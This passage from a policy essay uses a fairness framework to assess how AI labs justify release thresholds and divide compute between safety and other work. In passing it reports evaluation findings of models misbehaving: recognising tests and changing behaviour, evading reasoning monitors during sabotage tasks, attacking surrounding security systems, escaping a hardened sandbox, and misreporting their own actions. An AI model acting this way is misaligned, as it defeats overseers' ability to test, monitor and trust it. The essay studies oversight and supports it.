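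Even full publication may not be enough. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six forms of AI oversight, from rules for sentencing software to labs' voluntary commitments. Outsiders could check a sentencing tool like COMPAS if a court made its owner reveal the method. But recent frontier models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so a published test result may be accurate and still misleading. Rost was the only person who rated the six cases and offers the wider pattern as a hypothesis, but the problem with testing does not depend on those ratings.

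A fair procedure cannot supply the knowledge a lab lacks about its model. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that fair processes can reduce conflict over who has authority, but do not make AI systems less opaque or correct badly specified objectives. The best way to adapt accountability for reasonableness is to require the lab to publish its estimates as ranges, explain how the model might have misled its testers, and say in advance what evidence would change the decision.

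The lab would also have to say who bears the burden of proof. If engineers suspect a fault in an aircraft engine but cannot confirm it, the airline should delay the flight, because a crash is far worse than a needless delay. The same reasoning favours delaying the biology model. But the airline can inspect its engine and fly tomorrow, whereas doubts about a model might last for years. Fair-minded people will disagree about how long to go without its benefits.

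### Does a lab need authority or only openness?

A4R does not create authority, so a lab has to get it from somewhere else. An insurer can at least cite its contracts and state regulation. A lab has its customers' agreement and a company's general freedom to sell products, but it is doubtful that either entitles the lab to decide how much risk of an outbreak strangers should bear.

Saunders thinks those who make high-risk decisions should seek authority as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow. He took the idea partly from the Manhattan Project, which largely kept its work secret from Congress. His other example is OpenAI's first safety framework. Its "Critical" level covered models that could endanger humanity, but the initial draft didn't say whether the company would release one. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether people couldn't imagine wanting to release such a model.

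Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI promised not to release models in its top two risk levels unless it could reduce the risk. But the chief executive remained the main judge of whether a model was safe enough, and he could overrule the internal advisory group. Saunders wanted at least some people without a conflict of interest to help make these decisions, and ideally the public and people outside the United States.

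Some readers of Saunders's essay thought that informing the public mattered more than getting its authorisation. If people knew what the models could do, how the lab judged safety in practice and whether employees could safely report problems, these readers expected ordinary pressures to prevent the worst mistakes. One also worried that a company answerable to everybody would have to follow the crudest version of everybody's values, and that it would say less because people would misunderstand its statements. That reader thought a small group of trusted auditors working in the open would do better. Saunders conceded in the discussion that he had probably been too idealistic, but he still wanted labs to try to answer to more people.

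The case for openness is strong, and A4R already includes it in the publicity condition. Openness is also quicker than a vote and lets outsiders notice mistakes that an elected body might miss. But it works only if somebody who learns of a bad decision can do something about it. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that transparency about governments' algorithms can leave citizens dependent on experts, and the same would be true of the biology model. Most people could not interpret its test results without help from the lab or a handful of specialists, and even if they concluded that the risk was too high, the lab could still release the model.

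In 2024 this disagreement came up over SB 1047, a Californian bill on frontier AI that never became law. Anthropic successfully argued for removing a proposed state body that would have advised on the risks. It preferred holding companies liable for harm, which would let sceptics of catastrophic risk choose not to guard against it, "though they do so at their own peril". Saunders answered that others would be in peril too. He seems right, because a company cannot pay damages to a million dead people, and the threat of bankruptcy does little to restrain managers who believe the danger is imaginary.

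Openness may therefore be enough for a decision such as how often a chatbot should refuse harmless requests, which mainly affects customers who can go elsewhere. But if a decision could cause mass death among people who never agreed to the risk, a public body has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A legislature could set the limit and leave the lab to apply it to each release under the four conditions, much as an elected government sets a health budget and leaves a committee to choose the drugs.

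Even this would provide only part of the authority, because the outbreak could cross borders and a legislature in Washington would not represent the farmer abroad. If its law required the lab to publish its reasons, his own government could at least learn what risk the lab had accepted on his behalf and object before the release.

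## Do labs give public and relevant reasons for their deployment thresholds?

Frontier labs publish a good deal about how they decide on releases. Anthropic issued the first safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Google DeepMind's framework ties extra safeguards to "critical capability levels". The frameworks are uneven and mostly thin. An assessment of twelve of them against 65 criteria for managing risk gave scores from 8 percent to about a third, though it predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

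Those scores concern how well a company manages risk, but the publicity and relevance conditions require that the people exposed to the risk can see the company's reasons and recognise them as relevant. To meet them, a lab has to explain which capabilities make a model dangerous and how much danger it will accept in return for the benefits. Labs have been fairly specific about dangerous capabilities but have published very little about how much danger they will accept.

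### Anthropic's four thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Threshold | What the AI could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with a basic science education to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Keep its existing protections or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
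| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a weapon as destructive as COVID-19 or worse | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and warn policymakers about likely threats | A similar argument that also covers well-funded attackers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the AI will not commit such sabotage |
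| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and test its models' alignment | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious employees and the models themselves |

A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The existing protections include programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them.

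The research threshold is the most precise. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, AI progresses ninefold (3 × 3). At double that pace, two years of progress would happen in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic admits that it has found this threshold hard to define. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research enormously but other sources of progress ran out, so that the overall pace stayed at ninefold. Its reason was that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is not good evidence of that. One could object that the company would by then depend on AI for much of its research, whatever the pace. But Anthropic published both the rule and the reason for it, which NICE did not do when it chose its cut-offs for dying patients.

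Anthropic does not have to withhold a model just because it crosses a threshold. The company must carry out its own plan, but the "strong argument" is only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation for known weapons and for misaligned AI, but says it cannot promise to follow all the recommendations alone.

Anyone who reads NICE's manual can tell that a drug at £40,000 per QALY is above the normal range. The farmer in the outbreak example can't check the biology model in the same way, because the policy sets no level of remaining risk at which Anthropic would refuse to release the model. A precise limit would be hard to apply to an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten, but Anthropic could still describe, in words or rough ranges, a risk it would not accept.

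### What a Risk Report must contain

Anthropic has to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it explains why it accepts a risk. For the biology model, a report would have to describe how someone might misuse it, what tests showed about its abilities, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. Anthropic would also have to explain "whether, and if so why," it believes the benefits justify that risk. If it considers the risk significant in absolute terms, it has to say so, even when its model adds little to the danger from other companies' models.

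This risk-benefit determination is close to what Daniels and Sabin wanted from an insurer, since Anthropic must give a reason along with its decision. But Anthropic only has to consider benefits to the world as a whole. It could write that the biology model will save 50 lives and cause an expected 10 deaths, and the farmer would still not know whether anyone in his country is likely to be among the 50. He needs to know that to judge whether the exchange is fair to him.

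He might also have to wait months after the biology model's release to read why Anthropic thought it was worth the danger, because Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every new model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks, but the policy does not require a risk-benefit determination at that point.

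Under the policy, Anthropic can also remove material from the public version because of legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy. This list is explicitly incomplete, so Anthropic could remove material for other reasons too.

Of the grounds for secrecy, public safety is the easiest to accept. If testers found that the biology model helps most with one step in making a virus, naming that step publicly would help attackers, and the farmer has as much reason as anyone to want it kept secret. Intellectual property is harder to accept because it extends to "other confidential business information", a label a company could apply to much of its evidence about a model. A training method may be a valuable secret, but its value to shareholders gives outsiders no reason to accept a risk they cannot assess.

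Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, so readers can at least see where information is missing. It also sensibly defines a report as "significantly redacted" if a reader of the public version alone could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. This is almost the same as failing the publicity condition. For the most capable models, such a report triggers an outside review, which helps but does not give the public the missing reasons.

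### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

Anthropic's policy used to come closer to setting a limit. Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels", which implied that the company would pause if they did not. Anthropic removed that language when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

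Anthropic's old commitment to pause had an escape clause, as Williams and Freund explain. The 2023 version said Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless rival seemed about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The clause was in a footnote, and many people took the commitment as binding.

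Anthropic also gave up other commitments, though it kept the protections already in place. Its promise of security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing its more advanced future models became a recommendation for the industry. It dropped a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Under the old policy, if a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

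Anthropic's main argument for the change was that no single company can keep the world safe by stopping alone, because less careful rivals would then set the pace of development. It also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had would mean very costly safeguards or a pause.

An announcement two weeks before the rewrite shows how this pressure could matter. Anthropic had determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level researcher threshold, but said that crossing it was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which the threshold had not required. Anthropic abolished the threshold just as its models came close to it, which is grounds for suspicion.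 But the episode is equally good evidence for Anthropic's complaint about the incentive, and an outsider cannot tell which explanation mattered more.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, began with a rather negative view of Anthropic's rewrite and became more positive. If Anthropic had kept its promise to pause, it would either have paused and fallen behind, or used the escape clause and been tempted to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred that it drop the promise and openly explain why.

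Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in a blog post that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Williams and Freund reply that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic must, by its own logic, campaign harder for stronger rules.

Williams and Freund also doubt that going ahead after an alarming Risk Report will draw the public scrutiny that breaking a promise to pause would have. They worry that other companies may copy Anthropic's weaker promises without the extra disclosure. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions. Williams and Freund suggest some remedies that would be easy to adopt, such as requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability.

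Anthropic's rewritten policy mostly does better on the publicity condition. Anthropic now states openly that it may proceed, which tells people more than its earlier promise with a little-known exception. But it also removed nuclear and radiological weapons and all references to cyber operations, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the new policy. They guess that Anthropic no longer considered these risks likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic should give its reasons publicly, particularly for cyber operations, which led OpenAI to delay a model that same summer.

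### OpenAI's two decisions

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model can reach a High or a Critical level of dangerous capability. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and a Critical model must also have safeguards that meet this standard during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

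On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for a model called Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents compromised an outside company's systems while taking a hacking test, though Astra was not one of those agents.

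OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed the Critical rating. A model receives this rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have appeared in its training data, so it built another test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

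OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, on the grounds that its safeguards were good enough. In tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether models given a very hard task would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. Sol attempted the attack in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none.

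OpenAI published some unfavourable findings too. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and Astra could sometimes evade them when testers asked it to perform certain acts of sabotage. This is awkward because OpenAI relied on such monitors as a second line of defence. OpenAI answered that Astra evaded them mostly when testers told it to, and that it breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Because OpenAI disclosed the problem, outsiders can argue about whether that answer is good enough.

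*Path to Astra* does not explain why a refusal rate of 91.5 percent was high enough for release, or whether 85 percent would have blocked it. At the reported rate, if attackers made 1,000 requests like those in the test, Astra would comply with about 85, and OpenAI's other defences would have to prevent the resulting harm. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, so there was no settled framework to consult for the answer either.

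OpenAI's reasons are at least relevant. A criminal might use Astra to attack a hospital's computers. OpenAI argued that defenders need such models to find and fix flaws before attackers do, and it at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. The hospital may benefit from those fixes even if it never buys the product, so it has a better claim than the farmer to be part of a fair exchange. It could accept OpenAI's reasons as relevant and still think the company released the model too soon.

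The public learned of OpenAI's next decision from the Wall Street Journal, which reported on 28 September that OpenAI was scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over concerns its researchers had raised in internal tests (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision later that day (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the media that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) describes the deception as the model's failure to give an accurate account of its actions.

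Hardly anyone exposed to the model would call OpenAI's reasons for rejecting it irrelevant, but even a cautious decision to withhold a model sets a precedent. If OpenAI later releases a model that sometimes deceives its users, people will want to compare it with the one it rejected. They would need to know how OpenAI measured deception and how much it considered unacceptable.

Requiring a company to announce every model it shelves could backfire if investors punished it and managers became reluctant to shelve the next one. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing the test results some months later. It has already endorsed the general idea. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the news broke, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a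 model learns from rewards.

### "Others will build it anyway"

The argument behind Anthropic's rewrite concerns marginal risk, the risk one lab's model adds given the risks other developers' models already pose. OpenAI has a version of this argument. Under its updated framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision.

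Suppose five labs offer similar biology models, which together create a 5 in 100,000 chance of an outbreak that kills a million people, or 50 expected deaths. If one lab withdrew its model, most attackers would switch to another, and the chance would fall only to 4.8 in 100,000. The lab can therefore say that its model adds 2 expected deaths, although an equal share of the total would be 10.

The farmer has good reason to care about that difference, because he wants to avoid an outbreak and one lab's withdrawal would barely help him. Anthropic adds that a responsible developer that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. If that is true, he might be safer with a careful lab at the frontier. Such comparisons are also normal in health care, where NICE measures a new drug against the treatment patients would otherwise receive.

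But all five labs can make the same argument. If each answers for only 2 expected deaths, together they answer for 10, and nobody answers for the other 40. Fair-minded people look for terms that everyone could follow, and if every lab followed this reasoning, none would ever stop. A factory that poisons a river can't excuse itself by pointing to the factories upstream. The farmer complained that a lab had endangered him without offering a fair exchange, and his complaint still holds even if four other labs would do the same.

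The argument also depends on predictions about rivals, and a lab that wants to release its model has an interest in making pessimistic predictions. The release may also help make those predictions come true by pushing rivals to hurry.

In August, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer, which is some evidence that a lab can slow down alone. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks. Anthropic had meanwhile insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

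However, a lab can survive a delay of a few weeks much more easily than one of several years. OpenAI itself described its pause as costly and later argued that a lab holding back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI wants labs to agree on common limits instead.

People who bear the risk could accept marginal risk, the risk a lab adds to what its rivals already pose, as a relevant reason but not as a complete justification. It resembles an insurer's appeal to cost, which is relevant only once the insurer explains where the savings go. A lab would have to disclose the total risk as well as the risk it adds, give its evidence about rivals, and show that it is trying to end the situation it uses as an excuse.

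Anthropic has accepted most of these demands. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. The report must also cover the benefits of continuing and the steps Anthropic took to warn the public and encourage regulation.

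The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, must also explicitly approve it. The trust's approval is a useful check on executives who might be too quick to believe the worst of their rivals. But the policy does not specify who decides whether marginal risk played a "major" role, and neither the board nor the trust represents the farmer.

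Anthropic also accepts that the argument fails when its premise is false. If it has or will soon have a model that crosses the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It also promises to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument about its own.

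When the evidence is unclear, neither promise applies and Anthropic may go ahead. That will probably be the usual case, since Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. The farmer would have good reason to prefer the opposite rule, that a lab could cite its rivals only after showing that they were about to release something as dangerous.

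## Could the split of compute between safety and other work be justified in this way?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how it divides its computing power between safety and other work. Dividing compute resembles healthcare rationing more closely than deciding whether to release a model does, yet the labs explain it much less.

### Research, testing and safeguards

Suppose the lab with the biology model wants to stop people from using it to make a virus. The lab can use safety compute for research, such as training many small models to find out how to remove dangerous knowledge without damaging the rest. It can also use it for testing, such as sending the finished model thousands of dangerous requests, or for safeguards, such as running a second program that screens every conversation.

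Safety research can use almost any amount of compute and may find nothing. Most testing happens around a release, while safeguards need more compute as more people use the model. A lab whose product became popular could therefore report a rising share of compute for safety while its safety research shrank.

Labs disclose most about testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers attempts to trick the model, its honesty with users and how easily monitors can follow its reasoning. It also covers evaluations by outsiders, including the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover test results too. But readers cannot tell from a list of tests whether twice as much compute would have uncovered more problems.

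Labs publish research findings and plans. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it was "continuing to invest aggressively in alignment research" but gave no figure. It did give a cost for one safeguard, monitoring its own models.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It justified the commitment by saying that such systems might arrive within the decade and could cause human extinction, and that nobody knew how to control them. These are relevant reasons for devoting a lot of compute to safety, but they do not explain why OpenAI chose 20 percent over 10 or 40.

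OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for extra chips in between, but its leaders routinely refused this team's requests. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources were anonymous and disagreed about when the trouble began, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

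It is hard to say exactly what OpenAI failed to deliver, because one source told Kahn that the team never learned how to calculate the 20 percent. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year by July 2023. The pledge could mean 20 units a year for four years, or 20 units in total, at 5 a year. It could also mean 1 or 2 units a year at first, with most of the total in the fourth year. On that last reading, OpenAI still has time to keep its promise, because the fourth year ends in July 2027.

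The words "secured to date" also made the pledge smaller than it sounded. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites OpenAI figures that put its computing capacity, measured by the electricity it draws, at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 percent of the 2025 capacity. The compute OpenAI had "secured" may have included chips it had ordered but not received, which would raise that percentage. Still, a lab growing this fast can keep such a pledge while the share of its compute that goes to safety falls sharply.

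A letter from the U.S. Senate (2024) asked whether OpenAI planned to honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that it did, according to NDTV, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that at least 20 percent would go to "safety efforts across the entire company". The original announcement partly supports this wider reading, since OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But it also described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. Under Altman's wording, work such as testing ChatGPT for bias could count towards the pledge, which was about superintelligence.

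OpenAI may have had a good reason to change course. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they wanted rigorous testing and "empirical understanding". Kahn took this as a shift away from theoretical research on future models. A fair-minded person could accept that reason as relevant. But Altman presented the wider promise as the one OpenAI had already made, so people who cared about the research had no announced change to challenge.

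Kahn's sources also said that when Sutskever left, the team lost the only member with enough influence to get it compute. If they were right, the team's share depended more on who argued for its research than on how strong the arguments were.

### What 20 percent of monitoring means

The same percentage appeared in August 2026 with a different meaning. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" (inference is running a trained model, rather than training one). Some of the trade press made this sound larger. Constantin called it "a fifth of the machine", and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* gave the correct base but then referred to dedicating a fifth of a computing cluster to monitoring.

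If 15 of a lab's 100 units of compute run models that it monitors in this way, the monitoring takes about 3 units. OpenAI did not say how much of its inference the monitoring covers, and it warned that the compute needed varies substantially between workloads. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how much compute the monitoring uses in total.

OpenAI's reason was that more capable models are riskier to develop and test inside the company, so its safeguards had to stay ahead of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a spokesperson's statement that the cost reflects internal research, and eWeek reported that OpenAI would not pass it directly to customers. OpenAI gave a cost, a reason and some idea of who would bear the cost, which is more than it ever did for the 2023 pledge. It did not explain what the monitoring achieves with that compute.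 If monitoring with half the compute would catch nearly as many problems, an alignment researcher could reasonably ask to use the rest.

OpenAI also published a priority rule. After its stricter security standards left many computing jobs paused, it moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first. Because the rule was public, people whose projects had to wait could at least see why.

### Anthropic's public goals

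Anthropic's policy requires it to maintain a public list of safety goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, instead of giving safety a fixed share of compute. Anthropic admits that some safety work is hard to get resources for because it needs several departments to cooperate and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. It hopes a published goal will act as a "forcing function". For example, a security manager who needs engineers or chips can point out that without them the company will miss its goal and have to report the failure to its staff, its board and the public.

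The goals are not binding, and Anthropic redacts some of the public version. But it must discuss any missed goals in its Risk Reports, and it says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it could not meet them.

The change log in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records a small rationing decision. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of an experiment with extremely secure research networks from 15 May to 30 September. It moved the resources to fixing many ordinary security weaknesses, which it expected to improve safety more. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. Someone who favoured the experiment could dispute either judgement. In October Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the postponed goal, although it had put little work into the planned physical security.

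At the same time, Anthropic retired its alignment goal while it considered which goals would be most effective. Anthropic's *Previous goals* explains that part of the retired goal was to check a sample of training data against the principles the company publishes for its models. The check had found nothing that existing reviews missed, which is a good reason to stop running it. But Anthropic also conceded that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. Until it sets a new goal, it has no deadline pressing it to commit resources to that work.

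Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must also oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" to carry out the policy. This gives a senior person a duty to act when a safety team is short of resources, which might have helped the Superalignment team after Sutskever left. However, the policy does not define "sufficient", and the same officer decides how to interpret it. The duty covers only work under the policy, so it may not help a researcher whose project falls outside it.

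The reasons in the log are mostly about choosing one safety project over another. Anthropic explained why the network experiment had to wait for ordinary security work, but not why it couldn't do both by taking resources from its products or its next model. Similarly, an insurer that delayed heart operations to pay for cancer care would have to explain why it couldn't use its profits to pay for both.

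### Counting people and papers

Without figures from the labs, outsiders have tried counting safety staff. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, though she called her figures a rough estimate. A former researcher told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term risks had left.

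Headcounts are a poor guide to compute, though a sudden loss of staff is worth knowing about. The Superalignment team still had about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it, so a headcount would not have revealed the compute shortage its members complained about. It is also unclear whom to count, since one engineer may work on both training and monitoring.

The share of a lab's publications that concern safety is probably a worse guide. Labs rarely publish the research that improves their best models, so safety looks like a larger part of their work than it is. The count also depends on which sites are included. Anthropic posts much of its alignment research on a separate site, which a count of its main research page would miss.

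Even a lab's total compute is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Its estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo to investors by OpenAI, a competitor. Including or excluding the chips that cloud companies use to run the labs' models for their own customers could change the estimates by 10 to 25 percent. An outsider who learned how many chips a safety team had would still be unsure what share of the lab's total that was.

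### Dividing 100 units

Suppose the lab with the biology model had all the figures it wanted. It has 100 units of compute left to allocate and three proposals that need 50 units each, so it can accept two:

- Safeguards against misuse would halve the chance of an outbreak that kills a million people.
- Testing the model's medical advice would find dangerous errors. Records of past errors suggest that correcting them would prevent 10 deaths.
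- Serving more medical researchers, the product use, would speed up their work enough to save 4 lives.

If the chance of an outbreak is 1 in 100,000, the expected number of deaths is 10, and the safeguards would prevent 5 of them. The safeguards use 10 units of compute per death averted (50 ÷ 5). Testing uses 5 units (50 ÷ 10) and serving researchers uses 12.5 (50 ÷ 4), so the lab should give compute to both safety projects.

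But the chance of an outbreak is largely a guess. These are the costs per death averted if the true chance is ten times lower or ten times higher, a hundredfold range:

| Use of 50 units | Chance of 1 in 1,000,000 | Chance of 1 in 100,000 | Chance of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Testing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Serving researchers | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

At the low end of the range, the safeguards would prevent only half a death and the lab should serve the researchers instead, while at the high end the safeguards are by far the best use of compute. They overtake testing when the chance rises above 1 in 50,000, but the lab would fund both anyway. The decision changes only when the chance falls below 1 in 125,000, where the safeguards would prevent fewer than 4 deaths. That threshold is uncomfortably close to the lab's best guess, since a guess just over 20 percent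 lower would change the decision.

The lab might also do better by dividing a proposal. Suppose the first 25 units used for safeguards would prevent 4 of the 5 deaths, or one death per 6.25 units. The other 25 would prevent only one death, which is twice as many units as it takes to save a life by serving researchers. If serving half as many researchers would save half as many lives, the lab should use 25 units for safeguards and give the remaining 25 to the researchers.

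A lab can't justify any fixed share of compute for safety, including 20 percent, by showing that safety is important, since that would support almost any number. It has to show what the last few units of compute would achieve for safety and what they could achieve in other work.

### How this falls short of an ICER

The 12.5 units per death in this example work much like NICE's threshold, because they measure what the lab gives up by choosing safety. But NICE can compare a cancer drug with a knee operation because it measures both in QALYs. The example counted only deaths. Real safety work might also prevent a cyberattack on a hospital or keep a lab from losing control of its own models, and nobody has an accepted way to add these benefits together. Research is especially hard to value because a discovery might help every lab in five years or turn out to be useless.

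NICE also usually has trials that count how many patients lived and died. A lab can run good experiments, but they tend to measure a proxy for the harm. Anthropic, for example, built an automated system to find ways around its filters for biological weapons and compared it with outsiders competing for rewards. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and it took a day or two, while people had taken weeks or months. This is strong evidence that labs can use compute to find weaknesses. If Anthropic published how much compute the system used, outsiders could estimate how much it takes to find each weakness, but they still could not say how many outbreaks the work prevented.

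The NHS has a fixed budget, whereas a lab can rent more chips. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. So a lab that says it lacked the compute for a safety project has to explain why it didn't rent more, possibly at its investors' expense. This explanation matters less over a few months, when the lab's supply of chips is roughly fixed and every project competes for them. A quarterly compute budget like OpenAI's would therefore be a natural time to publish the reasons for the split.

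### Reasons a lab could publish

Despite these problems, a lab can explain its choice, and it could start by disclosing the split. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that labs publish an audited breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. In the paper's invented example, a lab spends 64 percent of its compute on making models more capable, 19 percent on serving customers, 2 percent on serving customers in ways that also help train models, 4 percent on safeguards and 4 percent on research that does not improve capabilities. The remaining 7 percent is idle.

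If real labs look anything like this, safety work competes for compute mainly with work on the next model, which suggests a different comparison from the one between safeguards and medical researchers. IFP, an American think tank, proposes encouraging labs to move resources away from automated AI research if it becomes too dangerous, for instance towards serving users and building applications. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a temporary pause could require companies to spend all their compute on running models. On either view, serving customers can be a safer use of compute than work on the next model, even though a lab would classify it as product work.

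Labs would have an incentive to call as much work as possible "safety". Training a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell. Dean and Larsen would count any project that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. They would also have labs describe a random sample of the other projects, perhaps 30, so that readers could judge the labels. They think robust auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that is a share of all compute, it is larger than the 4 percent for safety research in their example, so readers could not tell from the published figure whether safety research had doubled or disappeared.

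A lab could also publish the point at which its decision would change. In the example, it could say that it will pay for the safeguards as long as it estimates the chance of an outbreak is above 1 in 125,000. Biologists could then argue about whether the chance is higher than that, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure. The farmer could still object, as he could to a release, that the 4 lives the researchers save may all be in richer countries.

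Two labs could publish all this and still choose different splits, as the committees in North and South chose different weights, but each would have to defend its choice against particular alternatives. The most useful thing to publish might be a short quarterly list of the large requests for safety compute that a lab refused, with what it used the chips for instead. The public learned of the Superalignment team's refused requests only because people who knew the team's work spoke anonymously to a reporter, and it never learned OpenAI's reasons for refusing them.

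## Who could appeal against a lab's decision?

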